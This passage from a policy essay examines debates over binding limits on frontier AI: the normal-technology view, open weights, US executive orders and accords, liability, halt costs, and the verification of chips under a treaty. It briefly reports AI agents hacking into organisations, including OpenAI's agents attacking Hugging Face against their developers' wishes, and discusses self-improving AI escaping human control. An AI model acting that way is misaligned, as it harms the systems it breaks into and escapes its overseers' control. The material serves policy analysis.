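Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on different grounds. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control, as they did with electricity. They expect AI's effects to be large but gradual, and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

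A company can train a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it to read scans must test it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Those steps delay the benefits, but they also give doctors, insurers and regulators a chance to catch faults. On this view, safety depends largely on how people use a model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but a bank may notice a strange payment. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that "can't be used for bad things".

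They would therefore invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. In May 2026 they defended this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and called nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands) "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". If a thief steals one company's weights, the protection is gone. Faster software repairs, screening of DNA orders and better disease monitoring would help against any attacker, including one using a model unknown to regulators.

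Some regulators already work this way. The European Central Bank didn't need a law on frontier models to give the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. But the same article reports that some of the organisations that AI models broke into over the summer never noticed, so present defences are poor. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and warn that those that neglect it may have to resort to stricter, less effective measures. The case for resilience is also compatible with limiting developers until the defences exist.

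The normal-technology view would be hardest to defend if AI progress suddenly sped up. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and expects a profound jump in capabilities. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, summarises the technology writer Ramez Naam's case that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research and that each advance needs much more money and computing power. The essay also quotes a report on Anthropic's internal data in which METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of progress and on data that outsiders can't see, so the report is a reason to take the possibility of a sudden speed-up seriously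 but is far from conclusive.

Narayanan, a leading opponent of drastic limits, is open to a narrow one on AI that improves itself without humans. In a September 2026 note, he argues that humans will remain necessary for work that is hard to specify as a task, and that this bottleneck helps people stay in control. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could end that control, and he thinks it is arguably a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

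### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, study and modify them. Defenders argue that this keeps a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone will depend on. Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking permission, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier.

Supporters of open models also respond to the objection that criminals can download them. In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues argued that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. A model that repeats a published recipe for a poison adds little marginal risk. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar position that July, when it found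 too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it may not hold for later ones. Publishing the weights of a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, before anyone had fixed those vulnerabilities, could add a great deal of risk. The marginal-risk test would then support a restriction.

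Open-weight developers have much more to lose from an approval regime than from a disclosure law. They could publish a safety plan along with the weights, but they couldn't monitor every user or withdraw the model later. A regulator that required them to do both would in effect ban them from publishing the most capable models.

### Critics who expect a halt to backfire

Some people who worry about losing control of AI still oppose a halt. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on capable models. If developers stopped improving them, researchers would have to theorise about systems they couldn't test. She also expected a halt to shift development towards less careful countries and to end with a sudden burst of progress.

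*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a mere tool but suggests that they may be right to oppose drastic limits. It argues that if AI is extraordinarily powerful, a country that slows its own defensive work while its adversaries improve their attacks puts itself in danger.

Both arguments depend on what the halt would prohibit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so alignment researchers would have plenty to study, including models far more capable than those of 2023. Defenders could also keep using those models to find weaknesses in software. But an alignment method that works on today's models might fail on stronger ones, and researchers would not find out during the halt. How much this matters depends on whether weaker models fail in ways similar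 to stronger ones, and researchers don't know whether they do.

### The June order

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is the clearest official alternative to binding limits. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose who gets early access.

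Much of the order is a resilience plan. It created a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share the work of finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

Review under the order is voluntary, and a company that declined to take part would face no penalty. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Other agreements partly fill this gap. According to CSIS, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arranged to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

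The order's wording also explains how the government could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it does not forbid officials to use other laws, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The order therefore protected companies less than its language on licensing might suggest.

### The September accord

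Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord calls for companies to supervise themselves. "Super intelligence" in the title is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of controls:

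- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether it works.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

These would be useful checks if companies carried them out well. The first layer covers training, including the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a company with low standards could pass.

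CNA reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Observers should soon be able to see whether the companies met these deadlines. According to PYMNTS, the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so observers may not learn what the auditors found.

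In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, judges the accord by the committee's standards. By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, and the government must be able to verify, monitor and enforce it. The accord says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and a government lawyer would strike both words because they make a breach impossible to prove. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. But Trump calls the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

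Supporters of self-regulation see more promise in the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Companies can revise a voluntary standard within weeks, while Congress might need years to amend a law. Still, the companies that signed the accord agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," so they did not reject binding rules in principle.

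### Existing liability law

Courts can already make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Liability law has an advantage over a licence because nobody has to predict the danger. Liability law also lets each company look for the cheapest way to avoid accidents.

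The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts make companies pay for reckless behaviour while they still have the money. After a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk that the developer took. Suppose a model causes $10 million in damage in an accident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $1 billion, so the court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million.

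A judge would first have to decide that the chance was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a million, which is as hard after an accident as before one. The Supreme Court might also object, since it said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. In this example they would be 100 times the compensation.

Criminal law has a different gap. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, so it fits a thief who directs an AI agent much better than a developer whose agents broke in against the developer's wishes.

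### What a delay would cost

The most general objection to binding limits is that they delay the benefits of AI. If an AI system would have found a cure in 2030 and a law delays it until 2032, patients whom the cure could have saved will die in those two years.

A simple rule compares that cost with the risk. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, *q* the probability if they wait, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of waiting. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while waiting has an expected loss of *C* + *q* × *L*. Waiting is therefore better when

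*p* − *q* > *C* / *L*

If waiting costs $0.5 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%.

This makes the loss from a short delay look small, but the objection is stronger if one counts lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-year delay would have to cut its probability by more than 0.37 percentage points to save more lives than it lost, and a 20-year halt by more than 7. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could support a delay of several years but not one of 20.

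The rule counts only people alive now. Including future generations would strongly favour caution, since extinction would also prevent their lives. The rule also leaves out who gains and who loses, although investors collect much of the benefit of speed while everyone shares the risk. Finally, it assumes the decision is final, but a government could end a delay early if researchers made progress.

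It also needs numbers that nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy, and experts disagree by far more than half a percentage point. But a government that discards the estimates still has to choose, and letting developers go ahead also relies on a judgement about the risk. In practice, a delay is worth little unless someone uses the time to reduce the danger, and if *q* equals *p*, it achieves nothing even if it has no drawbacks.

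Some supporters of rapid AI development think a slower pace would delay progress less than it seems. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead governments to impose a much longer delay than the precautions needed to prevent it. This is plausible, but it supports pacing more than it supports a halt that might last for decades.

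The objection applies to every binding rule, but it is much stronger against rules that cause long delays. A duty to publish a safety plan delays almost nothing. If a 60-day review before release delayed all the benefits in the example by 60 days, it would have to cut the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points to justify the delay, while a long halt would have to cut it by far more.

### Whether approval protects the leading companies

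A company that has already paid to meet a regulator's requirements may welcome rules that impose the same cost on its competitors. Economists call the broader problem regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency that should control it. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes that some observers suspect this motive behind AI executives' calls for regulation.

Studies of drug regulation give this suspicion some support. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, and he blamed the law. But Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though less so than in America, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline. In 1990 Thomas found that regulation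 had severely damaged research at smaller American companies, while the largest had gained sales because they faced less competition.

Reactor licensing imposes a high fixed cost. NuScale, which designed a small nuclear reactor, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application to American regulators. The regulators certified the design in January 2023, about six years after NuScale applied. If an AI safety case cost as much, it would add 5% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI, but would take half the money of a start-up that had raised $1 billion. An estimate of $500 million is probably too high for AI, since NuScale would have had to do much of the engineering even without licensing.

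Lighter rules can also help large companies. When the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and tended to keep the biggest. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured a 17% rise in market concentration within a week. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of that year.

AI differs from these industries because training a frontier model is already too expensive for most companies. Few models have crossed the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a law that starts there would spare nearly every start-up, though it could still discourage the few that hope to catch up. A regulator could reduce the burden by running the expensive tests itself and charging each developer according to its revenue.

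In the United States, companies fought the toughest state bills, and the laws that passed were much milder. This suggests a different kind of capture, in which the leading developers may want rules weak enough that they hardly have to change, rather than tough rules that keep out competitors.

This objection is strongest against an approval regime, because an applicant must pay before it can sell anything. Disclosure and audits cost less, and most drafts place the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A halt would create the highest barrier to entry. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, companies could keep selling models they had already trained above 10^24 FLOP, but until the halt ended, a new competitor would need an exception to train one.

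### The power needed to enforce a limit

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could use parts of their proposed treaty for authoritarian ends, including the provisions for centralising AI infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. This concession matters a lot because they support a halt.

They expect enforcement to rely on a mix of existing and new powers, and they cite as precedents the US government's extensive surveillance, including of Americans, its inspections of nuclear facilities and its restrictions on publishing nuclear research. These precedents are not very reassuring, since many critics of government power object to that surveillance too. In the 1990s American officials treated strong encryption software as a munition, and prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread abroad, but never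 charged him. Under a ban on AI research, officials would have a reason to question many more people like him.

The danger would also vary between countries. Chinese researchers would have much less protection than American researchers, who could challenge an order in court and complain to the press. A treaty that required both governments to track AI scientists would give an authoritarian government a reason for surveillance that looks legitimate. Scher and colleagues mainly answer that a company in sole control of a superintelligence would be worse, but this applies only if superintelligence is coming.

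Other binding rules give officials less power. Under an approval regime, officials must be able to refuse a company's product, and they could misuse that power against a company they disliked, but they would not need to follow individual scientists. A disclosure law mainly gives officials access to documents.

The state could still abuse its power over AI if no new law were passed. In June, the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models without needing a new law. A statute that required written reasons and let a judge review the decision would have constrained the officials as well as the company. People who fear abuse of state power have good reason to oppose a research ban, but they also have some reason to want a carefully written law on when the government may stop a model.

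### Progress stored up during a halt

A halt might also make progress more sudden when it ends. Suppose governments freeze training for two years but let companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. Suppose also that the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold each year, and that better algorithms triple each year what developers can get from the same computation. After two years, a developer could begin a run worth 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 times the last one. Without the halt, developers would have made the same gain in several steps and could have learned from what went wrong at each.

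The halt in this example would not make superintelligence arrive sooner than it would have without one. It would exchange a series of intermediate models for two more years of preparation. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether safety researchers can make progress on existing models or mostly learn from new ones. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still want some to run existing models.

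Scher and colleagues' draft addresses much of this by restricting research as well as training and by letting the leading powers cap chip production. A government could also lift a halt gradually, for example by raising the compute limit tenfold each year and testing the new models before the next increase. These measures make the halt more intrusive or longer, so they strengthen the objections about state power and delay.

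An approval regime can cause a smaller version of the same problem. If the law controlled only public release, a developer could keep improving a rejected model for internal use. When the regulator finally approved a successor, the public would face a larger change than if it had seen each version. Checks before training and internal use would limit this. Disclosure rules cause very little of this buildup, because development continues and the government rarely intervenes.

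Progress stored up during a halt would be most dangerous if the halt collapsed while the chips still existed. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a departing country to give up its large chip clusters first, but a government that had decided to race could refuse. The other members would then have to choose between attacking its data centres and restarting their own training.

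## Whether a treaty's limits could be checked

A government that stops training AI models has to know that its rivals have stopped too. Verification, as treaty lawyers call this, would require finding out where other countries keep their AI chips, what those chips are running and whether anyone is doing forbidden research.

Much of the detailed work on verifying AI limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants the treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, but that most of the methods they examined need years of development. Until those methods are ready, inspectors would have to enter data centres and do by hand what the technology can't yet do. An early treaty would therefore require governments that distrust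 each other to give each other a lot of access.

### How many chips could break the limit

How much a hidden group of chips matters depends on how quickly it could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it does 4 × 10^14 useful ones. The time needed in seconds is then

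10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about five years, and 1,000 would take 29 days. The drafters' figure of two years for 16 chips assumes that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and sit idle less.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimated how small a data centre must be for satellites to miss it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a separate nonprofit.

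| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What a satellite would show if nobody hid the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | An obvious data centre |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Usually recognisable by its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 100 | 9½ months | Nothing distinctive |
| 16 | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in a month and still look like an ordinary building, so Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

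### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to follow, because so few companies make them. Inspectors could concentrate on TSMC and the three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). They could record each chip's serial number and follow the chip to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new production today, because governments could close the few plants involved if tracking failed. But chips could still disappear in transit, and inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

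Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Even a small share matters for the treaty if it contains enough chips. A group with 1% of the missing chips would have 10,000 of them, and if they were as fast as H100s, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days.

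Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and those it identified house only about 15% of the chips.

Satellites can fill part of this gap. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help if the power company cooperates, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

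Data centres are much harder to find when they are hidden on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. These judgements are based on public information, and the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

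### Inspecting a site

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a register and install cameras to detect any being removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

The inspectors' workload depends on how small a site the treaty covers. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly what 100 H100s use. Many of these have no AI chips, but someone would have to check. An agency the size of the IAEA, which oversees about 700 nuclear facilities, could plausibly cover the large data centres but not all the small ones.

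People can also deceive inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers in place of machines that had already left. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works and who is showing them around. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a room, so the inspector has to ask for unexpected actions and use a camera whose identity can be verified.

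Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking registered chips at random and requiring their owners to deliver them to an American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A treaty body could do the same at its own offices. Random requests would reliably catch large diversions but could miss small ones. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips, the chance that 100 random requests would all miss them is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If it had moved only 1%, the chance rises to 37%.

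They also reveal nothing about unregistered chips. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where it concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

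Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of a check on a chip's location has worked on H100s. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The check can't work while a chip is in a warehouse or in transit, and someone who extracted the chip's key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

Experts disagree about how close this technology is to being ready, mainly because they have different opponents in mind. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective for export controls, where it only has to make smuggling more expensive, which may be enough to make a smuggler give up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected on-chip controls to need another two to five years before they could withstand a capable government, which could devote a whole laboratory to defeating the chip.

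### Checking what the chips run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted use from forbidden training. One way is to account for the time each chip spends working. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips they would have to account for 99%, and the share would be higher if the operator could spread the run over several months.

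Inspectors could check the operator's records by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could check the operator's records against this evidence, but it would not help them find undeclared chips.

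A less intrusive approach is to guess what a chip is doing from signs such as its power use. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a government trying to disguise its training. Reinforcement learning makes it harder still, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does when customers use it.

Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a chatbot only need to send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment. But one group of 128 chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would also have to check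 what each group was doing.

A more ambitious idea is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each AI chip to check the chip's work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip controls.

If inspectors don't trust any of these methods, the operator can switch the chips off, which is quite easy to verify. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to check than a treaty that lets people keep using existing models, but it would be a far greater sacrifice because everyone would lose the use of those models.

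### Checking a ban on research

Research leaves less physical evidence than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, but Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be. The paper cites a study of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations. The draft treaty would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring.

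Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to notice. Inspectors could also review the training code at every declared data centre. If a secret group discovered a better method and tried to use it at one of these centres, inspectors would see the unfamiliar method and know that someone had broken the ban.

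Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best means of finding a secret project. Governments could set up a reporting system quickly, since it needs laws and money but no new technology. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Even combined with the draft treaty's offer of asylum, such rewards might not persuade members of a small group to report a project if they believed in it or feared their own government.

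Interviewing researchers, as the draft treaty proposes, also seems conceivable, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Interviewers might catch inconsistencies in their answers, but lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether someone is lying.

AI companies would be easier to watch. An AI program could read a company's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the program had access to all the code and that nobody could trick it. American regulators have stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, which is a precedent for the draft treaty's resident auditors.

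Most of these methods depend on human researchers, who can talk or make mistakes. If AI systems learn to do the research by themselves, a secret project will need chips but very few people. Scher expects much AI research to be automated within the next several years. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since a government could use one both to run experiments and to run the AI systems that do the research.

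A research ban is much easier to check at a large company than in a small secret group. Stricter checks would narrow the difference, but they would require more of the surveillance that critics of a halt already fear.

### The export-control record in 2026

The United States already tries to keep its most advanced chips out of China, and its record gives some idea of how well governments can track chips today.

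American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted AI chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department didn't blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to the case. The department had added no other company to its blacklist since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

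If the suspicions are correct, the main failure was slow enforcement. The Commerce Department had a suspect and knew where to look for evidence, yet it took 18 months to act. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that the department's agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Enforcement of a treaty could also be slow if the official who receives an inspector's report has commercial or diplomatic reasons to wait.

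Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the US blacklisting of Megaspeed lacked a provision that extends such bans to chips made abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The department replied that other rules already made it illegal to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made.

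Chinese developers could also rent computing power in overseas data centres, which would let them use restricted chips without importing them. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where their owner had declared them. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November. Three days later, new controls took effect that require a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. Treaty inspectors would likewise have to find out both where a chip was and who was using it.

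Location checks on chips are only now coming into use. In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act would make the government require such checks on exported advanced chips. It passed a House committee unanimously in March, and by early December legislators were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. It is too early to tell how well the checks will work.

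Legal sales are easier to trace than smuggled chips, which may leave no records. Inspectors could start from records like those released in November, which show that by May the department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

This record shows that governments are not ready to track chips for a treaty. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the American export-control agency has a fairly small budget and outdated technology. It also has to work in countries that may not want to help, whereas a treaty would oblige those countries to open their data centres. But a treaty's inspectors might have to catch governments, which can hide chips better than smugglers can.

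### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Even perfect tracking wouldn't keep a fixed limit effective forever, because algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this improvement by looking for newer models that match an older one but needed less training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold, the figure the treaty's drafters assumed, to 60-fold.

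Suppose training a model takes 10^24 FLOP today and the requirement falls sixfold each year. After three years, developers could train an equally capable model with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times less computation. The table shows how this reduction depends on the yearly rate.

| Yearly gain | Reduction after three years | FLOP then needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
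| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 12 minutes |

With a sixfold gain, the run would need less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty starts to require permission. Someone could then legally use a permitted set of chips to train a model that was originally at the edge of the treaty's ban. The 60-fold rate probably couldn't last for three years, but even at the lowest estimate, a five-year project would take about two months.

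People with few chips may pose a smaller threat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones, so a secret group with 16 chips might gain much less than the usual estimates suggest. But this result relies on extrapolation, and it doesn't cover more recent gains from letting models work longer on each answer.

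A research ban should also slow the erosion of limits on computation. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the computation needed for a given capability had been falling sixfold a year, and a cut in research to a tenth slowed progress in proportion, it would fall by a factor of only 1.7 over three years. Scher calls his guess speculative, and the remaining researchers might well be unusually productive or have help from AI systems.

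Advances in distributed training would also let developers train one model across many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days if slow connections didn't delay the training. The draft treaty forbids linking chips like this, but inspectors would struggle to detect it. Governments could lower the number of chips allowed without monitoring or look for suspicious internet traffic, but either would mean monitoring more people.

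### Which limits could be checked today

A higher limit would be easier to check. To finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, a cheat needs only about 80 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 8,000, which is close to the size that satellites can find. If the United States and China admitted inspectors now, they could probably verify a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP fairly well, unless a government had carefully hidden a large site. But the higher limit would also allow much more capable models.

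Inspectors could also check the 10^24 limit at declared data centres if operators switched off any chips whose work they couldn't account for. Inspectors could not yet rule out a hidden site of a few hundred chips, because that would require a nearly complete register of chips already sold. Building the register depends more on police work and cooperation than on new technology. New technology matters most for letting companies keep using their chips while proving that they aren't training on them. Even with that technology, limits on small-scale research would remain the hardest to check.

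A treaty's limits will become harder to check if governments wait. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, considers algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 or more chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. No inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, a treaty would have to control how people used even small groups of chips.

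Barnett therefore wants governments to act while large training runs still need large data centres. His warning is most persuasive for a chip register, because each year of unrecorded sales adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. A register would also help to enforce export controls.

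## Whether the United States and China would agree

A limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China. People who doubt that these two would join usually make the race objection, which is that a country that holds back gives the lead to a rival that doesn't. President Trump expressed a similar view on 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said, using his abbreviation for "super intelligence", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, so he evidently doesn't think the race rules out every agreement.

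### When racing pays

Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race or to restrain their developers. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 3, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If either or both race, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would lower each country's payoff by 100, which reduces each country's expected payoff by 100*p*.

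| A country's own choice | What it gets if the other restrains | What it gets if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 0 − 100*p* |
| Race | 10 − 100*p* | 3 − 100*p* |

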